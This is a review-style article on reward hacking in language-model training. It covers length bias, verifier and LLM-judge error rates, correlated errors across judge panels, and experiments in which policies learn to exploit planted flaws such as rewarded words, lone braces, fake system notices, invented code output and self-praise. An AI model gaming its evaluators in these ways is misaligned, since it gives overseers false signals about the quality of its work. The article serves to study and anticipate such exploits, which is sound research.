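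They tested a published correction by Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits the trend of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On a set of everyday requests, this cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Within prompts, however, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and most of the reward models now penalised length. Best-of-N depends only on the within-prompt correlation, because it chooses among answers to the same prompt. The pooled correlation is also affected by some prompts calling for longer answers than others, so an auditor who checked only that figure would wrongly conclude that the length bias had almost gone.

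With 64 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, the correction lowered the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 61.2%, and for one reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' method raised the average to 62.8% and brought the within-prompt correlation on these problems close to zero. On everyday requests, however, it made the selected responses worse for one of the five reward models.

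Correcting one bias can also push a policy toward another. If a policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, a penalty on length will make its answers both shorter and more confident. In training runs by Lamparth and colleagues, a strong length penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature, because the result depends on which features occur together in the policy's own responses.

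### Which way checkers and judges err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compiles verifier error rates from 58 studies. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general-science questions, where a correct answer can take many forms, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. LLM judges tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers.

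| Evaluator | Tested on | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 500 mathematics problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| LLM judge | The same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Mathematics reward model | Artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The last row is an exception to the usual direction of error for model-based verifiers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. Unit tests are programs too, but they accept bad code whenever they don't run the faulty part. In one study, an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled software tasks. When language models wrote stricter tests to fix this, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

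Many of these errors follow simple patterns. Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers because of their language, formatting or notation. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. One checker accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more. Some LLM judges approve answers that consist of a single symbol, such as a lone brace.

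A judge's error rate may change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge working without a reference answer that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot.

### Why a panel of judges shares its errors

Developers sometimes try to cancel out a judge's errors by taking a majority vote among several judges. How well this works depends on whether they err independently. If the errors of k judges each have variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation φ, the variance of their average is

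(v/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ).

For n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally variable:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli applied this formula to nine judges from seven developers. Their errors had an average correlation of φ = 0.391, so n = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. Adding similar judges would barely raise n, because it cannot exceed 1/φ ≈ 2.6. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for simulated judges that had the same individual error rates but erred independently. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

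When most judges make the same mistake, the majority vote is wrong too, just as pooling raters preserves the biases they share. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 items out of 1,000, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Giving the more accurate judges more weight cannot recover information that none of them has, and the stable methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

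By the same formula, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies that people's errors have correlations of only about 0.08 to 0.16, lower than those of the judges. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a bias that most people share would not count as an error.

Kohli's panel included models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of ten weaker open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Combining strong and weak judges raised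 the effective number of independent votes, but the three strong judges alone still gave the most accurate majority vote on this benchmark.

Most of the correlation between judges' errors remained after both studies adjusted for question difficulty, which could make unrelated judges fail together. Wrong reference labels are another possible cause, because a judge that answers correctly appears to err when the label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change in the correlation among the open-weight judges. The three strong judges err so rarely that a few wrong labels would affect their measured correlation more.

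A flaw can matter in training even if only one judge has it. If that judge scores every response, the flaw will recur whenever a response triggers it. A panel could outvote that judge, but only if the other members don't share the flaw.

### Errors the policy cannot use

Correlated errors show that mistakes depend on the item, but an item includes both a question and a response, and the policy controls only the response. A wrong answer key for one problem is a systematic error by the definition used here, but it doesn't give the policy a trick that works on other problems. Such errors are common. Gupta and Joshi cite wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. Another study in their survey found that a judge without a reference answer rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest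 quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter.

Errors of this kind need not grow during training. One study in the survey trained a model on programming problems with incomplete tests, some of which passed wrong programs. This inflated the model's training reward, but its accuracy on other problems did not suffer, and false positives were no more common after 800 steps. The errors depended on gaps in particular test suites, and the model did not find a general way to exploit them.

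Some biases that a policy could exploit have also shrunk. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs a better response with a worse one and varies their style. In its easy setting the better response also has the more appealing length and formatting, and in its hard setting the worse one does. A reward model that cared only about content would score the same in both. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists these accuracies for older models and for the newer series introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025):

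| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

Both older models do worse than chance when style favours the wrong response. The newer model with the same size and Llama base gets 86.5% of those pairs right, and a version trained on more data gets 93.5%. The smallest new model has improved much less.

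Wang and colleagues found that the same 86.5% model rewards triple spaces and invented quotations. Its developers had greatly reduced a bias towards length and formatting that researchers had known about for years, but other systematic errors remained because nobody had thought to look for them.

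## Why would a flaw be easier to learn than the intended behaviour?

A reward model and a policy can each learn something simpler than the designers intended, but "simpler" means something different for each. A reward model may learn to detect a feature that often accompanies quality, such as length, instead of quality itself. A flaw is easy for a policy to learn only if the rewarded feature is easy to write.

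A feature that is hard to isolate in a reward model may be easy for a policy to produce. Fein and colleagues could not cleanly delete sycophancy from reward models, but a policy can exploit it by repeating the user's suggestion. Conversely, if a judge accepted any answer containing one particular string of 20 random letters, the flaw would be very simple, but a policy would almost never write that string.

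### Shortcuts in the reward model

A shortcut is a rule that works on data like the training data but fails once conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many examples. Image classifiers recognised cows on grassland but not on a beach, because they had relied on the background. Another network, trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays, did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped in training because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than others. The paper also links reward hacking to shortcuts, citing a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing.

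The training data often doesn't show which rule the designers wanted. In a toy example, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of an image and moons in the other two corners. Shape and location both gave the right answer every time, and a small network learned location.

Networks can learn a simple rule even when a more accurate one is available. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data in which a single threshold on one number predicted the label 95% of the time. Each of several other numbers predicted it perfectly, but through seven alternating bands of values. Networks trained on all the numbers used the threshold alone and scored about 95% on new data, while networks trained on only the banded numbers reached 100%. The networks that used the threshold scored 98% or more on their training examples,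 which suggests that they memorised the exceptions instead of learning the better rule.

The strength of this simplicity bias depends on the training algorithm. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) report in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that ordinary gradient descent tends to learn features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon, a newer algorithm used to train DeepSeek-V4, learns them together. They trained networks on handwritten digits with one added pixel whose position revealed the digit. Gradient descent produced networks that were better at reading digits without the pixel when it was faint, while Muon did so when it was bright. A prominent shortcut is therefore a greater risk under ordinary gradient descent, and a faint one under Muon.

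### How much data it takes to outgrow a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict when more data will move a network from a shortcut to a more complex rule. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels for N examples when they already have the inputs. You could send a rule p that predicts the labels, followed by whatever information the rule leaves out. The expected total in bits is

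L(p) + N × E[−log₂ p(y | x)],

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description and the second term is the cost of the labels given the rule. An ideal compressor picks the rule with the lowest total. A short, inaccurate rule wins when N is small, because a long rule has too few labels over which to repay its cost.

Suppose a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Longer responses are often better, but the raters also have a slight bias towards length. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a rule predicts 70% of the choices correctly and assigns each prediction a 70% probability. Sending the labels would then still take an average of 0.881 bits each.

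| Rule | Bits for the rule | Accuracy | Bits per label | Total for 1,000 labels | Total for 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 50 | 70% | 0.881 | 931 | 88,179 |
| Quality alone | 5,000 | 90% | 0.469 | 5,469 | 51,900 |
| Quality plus the length bias | 5,050 | 92% | 0.402 | 5,452 | 45,268 |

With 1,000 comparisons, length alone is by far the rule that needs the fewest total bits, counting both the bits to describe the rule and the bits to encode the labels using it. Above roughly 10,400 comparisons, quality plus the length bias needs the fewest. Quality alone, the rule the designers want, never does. The length bias adds only 50 bits to the rule and saves 0.067 bits per label, so including it reduces the total after about 750 comparisons, long before there is enough data to justify learning quality.

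If the raters had no length bias, the third rule would have no advantage, and the learner would favour quality alone from about 12,000 comparisons onward. More data can therefore correct a shortcut that the reward model took because it had too few examples, but not a bias in the ratings themselves. These figures quantify what Yudkowsky calls "compactly describable" errors. When an error takes few bits to describe, little data is needed to justify including it in the learned rule.

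Marty and colleagues tested their account by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit in a small image was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's colour matched the answer 75% of the time and its shape always did. The networks relied on colour when they had few images and on shape when they had many. In another experiment, the researchers made 15% of the labels disagree with the digit and added watermarks that, together with the colour, determined the label exactly. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on shape. With more data, they learned the hundred watermark patterns and relied less on shape, the intended rule, because the watermarks and colour together fitted the labels better.

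Across many such variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Shah and colleagues' networks never switched, but this is not clearly a counterexample. They had enough data to learn the banded rule by itself, but perhaps not enough for its extra accuracy to outweigh its greater length.

Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's description length from how many examples a network needs to learn it. Their theory can therefore predict when a network will switch from colour to shape, but it assumes that colour is easier to learn and doesn't explain why. There is no agreed definition of an easy feature. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing definitions, including a feature that varies slowly across inputs, one that a model with few parameters can learn, and one that a short program can compute.

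Unlike these small networks, reward models start from pretrained language models. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex rules, because the network has already learned much of the structure those rules need. A reward model built on a good language model should then need fewer comparisons to learn quality, but training would still favour learning the raters' biases.

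Preference data do contain such regularities. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases to differences between the chosen and rejected responses in widely used training data. Further training on pairs in which one response had more of the unwanted feature reduced the average mismatch between the models' preferences and people's by 6.9%, so most of it remained.

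### What the policy has to write

A shortcut in the evaluator affects the policy only through responses the policy can write. Sounding certain is a small change for a language model. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models how confident they were of answering a question correctly, using prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence. They then subtracted the model's average internal state when it expressed low confidence from its average when it expressed high confidence. Adding a multiple of this difference while Llama-3.1-8B was writing raised its stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the confidence to 18%.

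The same change, computed only from mathematics problems, also raised the model's stated confidence on trivia questions from 24% to 77%. Miao and Ungar also looked for the direction that best predicted whether a model's answer was right. In the model where they compared the two, this direction was almost at right angles to the one for stated confidence. A model can therefore express more confidence without becoming more accurate. When the model had to solve the problem in the same response, raising its stated confidence reduced its accuracy.

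Length can be controlled in a similar way. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports directions that govern how long a model reasons, and finds that the model has set them before it writes its first word. These experiments edited a model's internal state directly rather than training it, so they don't prove that reinforcement learning makes the same change. But they show that one small adjustment is enough to alter confidence or length across many prompts.

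Learning to solve a problem that the policy usually gets wrong is harder than learning to add a confident last line. If a solution has ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it will produce a fully correct solution about once in 1,000 attempts. Even at 80% per step, it will succeed only 11% of the time. A confident last line also contains about ten words, but the later words depend on the earlier ones. Once the policy has written "I have checked", its pretraining makes a suitable ending likely, so training mainly has to raise the chance of starting the sentence.

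A pretrained language model can already produce many features that an evaluator might overrate, because the text it learned from includes flattery, boilerplate, bullet points, invented detail and every degree of confidence. Further training only has to make the model use the overrated features more often.

### Pretraining makes honest work cheaper too

The same reasoning supports the most serious objection to the premise, which is that honest work could be as easy to learn as cheating if training only has to bring out existing abilities. Language models also learn mathematics, programming and clear writing from their pretraining text.

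Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's weights. Nobody can compute this length exactly, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit. On grade-school mathematics, the pretrained models they tested started below 30%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

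How easily a model learns a behaviour depends on its pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get the smaller Olmo3-7B to score at most 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about five million bits. After the developers trained the model further, a program of around 10,000 bits was enough to get close to its best score, though that training had included problems from the same dataset.

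Reinforcement learning can also raise accuracy with a tiny change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers, totalling 26 bytes. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 76% to 91%. The sentence "I have checked this result and it is correct" takes 44 bytes as plain text. The comparison is rough because neither figure counts the language model needed to use those bytes, but an honest improvement can clearly have a short description too, so we can't tell it from cheating by length alone.

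Morris and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model they trained may already have known enough and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They add that it may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A Llama model improved less from such small updates and needed about 500 parameters to reach 85%. They tested only mathematics.

The objection is strongest for tasks that the policy can already do because pretraining has made honest work common. If a policy gets 76% of its answers right and is trained against the imagined judge, which accepts every right answer and 60% of confident wrong ones, its average score is at least 0.76. A confident wrong answer scores only 0.6 on average, so training makes such answers rarer.

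A flaw can be easier to learn than the intended behaviour when a task remains hard after a small adjustment to the model. Morris and colleagues tested their model on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Training 13 parameters raised its accuracy from 3.3% to 16%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it only to 20%. Honest attempts at the other 80% would mostly have earned nothing, while a confident line could have earned reward from a judge that was swayed by it. This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation took hold only on hard prompts. How hard a task is depends on the policy being trained, so the same task may be easy for a stronger starting model.

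### Crude and subtle flaws

How hard a flaw is to exploit depends on how much information the policy needs about the evaluator. With a crude flaw, the evaluator rewards the same feature on almost every prompt, so the policy can pad every answer or end it with a confident line without any information about the evaluator. Sycophancy requires slightly more information, because the response has to match the user's opinion, but the prompt states that opinion.

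To exploit a subtle flaw, the policy must fit its response to the evaluator's particular habits. If raters never check citations, a crude exploit is enough: the policy can invent all of them. If raters check only the first two, the policy must put real citations first and invented ones later, which is harder but still less work than finding real sources throughout. If a judge checks every step of a proof and misses only one unusual kind of algebraic slip, the policy must write a proof that is sound everywhere else and place the slip where it helps. On many problems, this will be about as hard as writing a correct proof.

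Exploiting a subtle flaw requires something like a model of the evaluator, whether or not the policy represents it explicitly. Pretraining may make this model easier to learn, since the training text contains a great deal about how teachers, reviewers and customers judge things. The scores also provide information about the evaluator. Morris and colleagues point out that an accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, so a group of eight responses yields at most eight bits about a prompt. A long run collects many thousands of verdicts, enough in principle to reveal a complicated habit in the evaluator's judgments. But early in training, the policy is much more likely to write a crude exploit than a subtle one.

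A flaw thus tends to be easier to learn than the intended behaviour when the flaw is crude and the policy seldom gets the task right. This is less likely to hold when the policy already does the task well, or when deceiving the evaluator takes nearly as much skill as doing the task.

This limit applies mainly to evaluators that only accept or reject. A correct answer already gets the maximum score from such an evaluator, so a confident last line can't raise it. Many reward models instead give a score with no fixed maximum, and a feature they score too highly can raise the score of a good response as well as a bad one. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedging even in correct answers. A policy trained on such scores can keep giving good answers and still gain by sounding more certain.

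## Which flaws does training find first?

A real evaluator usually has many flaws, but training tends to make a policy exploit only one or two of them. To study which ones, researchers need to know the flaws beforehand and measure the true reward separately. Three teams ran such experiments in 2026. One planted errors in a program that checks arithmetic, and another added biases to an LLM judge. The third used flaws that real judges already had and controlled how often the policy produced each exploit.

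### Errors planted in an arithmetic verifier

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for 500 steps, using a variant of GRPO. A program can always compute the right answer, so the researchers could track the true reward while training with a verifier they had made unreliable.

The verifier made random errors in some runs and systematic errors in others, such as errors that depended on a particular word. The table gives each model's accuracy on new sums after training.

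| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
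| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly just delayed learning. A policy can escape a systematic false negative by avoiding whatever triggers it. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its responses. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

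Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, the policy learned to produce them, and by about step 50 the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer. Rewards then hardly differed between answers, so the policy had little to learn from and accuracy levelled off.

But some systematic false positives are hard to exploit. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept any response whose length was within a certain range, the flaw usually only delayed training. The policy exploited it most when the range was near 300 tokens, roughly the length that correct answers reached under a perfect verifier.

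False negatives can also do lasting harm if the policy cannot avoid them. Rewording an answer can satisfy a verifier that rejects its formatting, but it cannot make a correct program pass a test whose expected output is wrong. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes training on programming problems, some of which had tests that were unverified or that rejected the official solution. Training settled on a worse policy, perhaps because the model abandoned correct algorithms for those problems. In another run, the researchers added problems whose weak tests passed wrong programs, and accuracy on separate problems dropped suddenly midway through training.

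### Why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the policies opened with it and then mostly solved the problem correctly. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code and then made up its output. One such response gave −33.054 for the sum above, where the right answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing a pattern would receive from a perfect verifier. If S_t is the set of sampled responses containing pattern t, and A\*(y) is the advantage of response y calculated from true rewards, then

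C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ_{y ∈ S_t} A\*(y).

Suppose one response in a group of four is correct. Its true advantage is about +1.73, and that of each wrong response is about −0.58. A pattern that appears in the correct response and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, while a pattern that appears only in wrong responses has one of about −0.58. Multiplying a pattern's conditional advantage by its frequency gives the average push it would get from correct grading alone. If that push is positive, the pattern can become more common even without the flaw, because training reinforces it along with good answers.

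To test the idea, the researchers chose about 60 three-token phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's responses. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a verifier that accepted any response containing that phrase. The four phrases below illustrate the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
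| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, whether or not they were common. The model trained on "to the result" used the phrase whenever it added a number and still got many sums right. It had found the flaw, but didn't need to do worse arithmetic to exploit it.

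When the conditional advantage was negative, the result depended on how common the phrase was initially. "Let me verify" began about 6% of responses, and these were worse than average, so reinforcing correct answers made the phrase rarer until it faded away. The model then learned arithmetic almost normally. "Reason step by" started out about twice as common and came to dominate, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Even the less common phrases appeared in about one response in twenty, so the results are weak evidence about much rarer ones.

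The same flaw can also affect two policies differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. But when the verifier rewarded "Certainly", the model plateaued much lower than the base model did. The researchers suggest that it could already give many correct answers without opening with "Certainly", so rewarding the word did little to encourage correct work.

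### A narrower error that did more harm

An evaluator that makes fewer mistakes at the start of training can still produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer so that it accepted them on only one side. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted and lowered its initial false-positive rate, but both models did worse, especially OLMo.

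The researchers suggest that the one-sided error pushed the policy towards overestimates or underestimates. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110. A policy whose answers scatter by a few units is most likely to pass if it aims at 100. If the verifier accepts only the narrower range from 100 to 110, the same policy does better by aiming at 105, so training rewards it for overestimating.

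Occasional accurate grading helped more with plateaus than with collapses. A perfect verifier at one step in ten largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Biases added to a judge

Arithmetic has one right answer, but developers also train models on open-ended tasks that an LLM judge scores against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL for this kind of training. One judge gives a response an ordinary rubric score, which serves as the measure of quality. A second judge looks for one chosen feature. The policy's reward is

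proxy reward = rubric score + α × b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The main experiments used α = 0.5. The rubric score can contain mistakes of its own, but in a check of 24 training steps it differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. On each, they separately rewarded certain words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed format. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where the proxy reward had clearly diverged from the rubric score and the rewarded feature was common among top-scoring responses. Because that step depends on the thresholds for "clearly" and "common", they tried 12 pairs and used the most frequent result.

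| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Friendly tone | None | Not reported |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | None | Not reported |

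The odds ratio measures whether a feature tends to accompany good work early in training. Let B mean that a response has the feature and T that its rubric score is above 0.5. Then

OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))].

If 20% of successful responses and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 0.25 and 0.43, and the odds ratio is 0.58. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and bad responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues calculated the odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, before exploitation began by their measure.

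Within each dataset, the policy exploited features sooner when they had higher odds ratios. The researchers' explanation, which resembles the one for conditional advantage, is that training on the rubric reinforces a feature that often appears in good responses, so the policy produces it more often and collects more of the bonus.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited, since it comes from six settings and the relationship is less consistent between datasets. When the researchers changed the bonus, α, to 0.3 or 1.0, the word bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct but still appeared much sooner. At α = 1.0, the odds ratios were 0.87 and 0.95, and the biases appeared at steps 70 and 262, respectively. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. The researchers suspect that the two unexploited features were too uncommon in their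 datasets for training to find them in the time available.

Once exploitation had begun, its growth seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it succeeded in 100% of 300 trials for words, 98.67% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. In training, the format exploit took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus, while the word exploit on HealthBench grew from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps. Only one exploited setting involved a feature this difficult, so other differences between the settings could explain the slow growth.

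Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage. On HealthBench, training without an added bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. With the tone bonus, which training found first, the score was 43.2. When a feature accompanies good work, training finds it easily, and the policy can adopt it without losing much quality.

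### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues studied naturally occurring flaws. They measured how often seven judges accepted each of 14 kinds of worthless answer to mathematics problems, including a single brace, a fake system notice and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced any of these on its own, so the researchers taught it to write them.

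To prepare three starting policies, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third, and the policy that got each rate varied by pattern. This separated a pattern's frequency from the judge's tendency to accept it. A judge might accept the brace equally often in every run, but the policy would write it far more often in some runs than in others.

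Before each run, Lyu and colleagues calculated each pattern's exposure, which is the policy's propensity to produce it multiplied by the judge's rate of accepting it. They predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure. They counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

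The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In five of these, the first pattern it exploited was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy wrote most often. The researchers then ran six more tests with only two taught patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would predict that one pattern would be exploited first, and either frequency or acceptance rate alone would predict the other.

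| Prediction based on | Correct in the 12 main runs | Correct in the 6 two-pattern runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Policy's propensity alone | 2 | 4 |

The acceptance rate still helped predict *whether* the policy would exploit a pattern. Across all patterns in 24 of the main runs, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and the acceptance rate alone did so 93.7% of the time. These figures are high partly because a policy can't gain reward from worthless answers if the judge rejects them all. Ranking patterns by the judge's ordinary accuracy was right only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

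Exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step, also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. The best fit to the 12 runs put the onset at about step 281/x^1.03, where x is the exposure. An exposure of 2 gives an onset around step 138, and an exposure of 4 gives one around step 67. Onset would scale this way if an exploit needed a roughly fixed number of rewards to become established, but the actual number ranged from 234 to 804 across the exploited patterns. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation began between steps 40 and 60, somewhat earlier than predicted but always within the range the researchers had recorded beforehand.

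### What happens after fixing one flaw

Developers who notice an exploit may try to block it, so Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first, because it had been exploiting a different one. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy then exploited another pattern, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

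Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs, while acceptance rate alone predicted it in none. The exception was the run with the fake system notice, because the notice had high exposure but earned little more reward than an ordinary answer.

The first exploit was not always the last. In three of the two-pattern runs, the other pattern appeared 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced the first by the end. One of these runs began with a lone brace in 2.5% of responses and the words "Thought process:" in 0.7%. The judge accepted the brace 69% of the time, "Thought process:" 86% of the time and the starting policy's answers overall about 21% of the time. Using the push on a logit, p_i(r_i − r̄), the two patterns compare as follows:

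- brace: 0.025 × (0.69 − 0.21) ≈ 0.012
- "Thought process:": 0.007 × (0.86 − 0.21) ≈ 0.005

The brace therefore spread faster at first. Once nearly every response was a brace, the average score approached the brace's own score of 0.69, so using a brace no longer gave an advantage. "Thought process:" still scored 0.17 above average and could replace it. In all six runs where a later exploit appeared, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

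Training can switch to a better exploit only if the policy still produces it. In another two-pattern run, the judge accepted the more common pattern 61% of the time and the less common one 90% of the time. The less common pattern disappeared from the policy's responses before it could become dominant, so the policy kept the worse exploit, whereas a perfect maximiser of the judge's scores would have switched.

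### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues sorted problems by how often the untrained policy solved them in eight attempts, classing those it solved once or twice as hard and those it solved five to seven times as easy. They then ran 12 pairs of experiments, and the two experiments in each pair differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones. In the other five, it didn't exploit the judge on either set.

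Early in training, the judges accepted the same share of worthless answers, 14.7%, on each problem set. But they accepted far fewer responses overall on hard problems, so an accepted exploit received a larger advantage there.

Lyu and colleagues built this competition into a score that they could calculate before training:

expected advantage = p(a − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀)),

where p is the pattern's propensity, a its acceptance rate and q₀ the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's responses overall. This score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Most of the improvement came from easy problems, where some patterns had high exposure but little advantage over ordinary answers.

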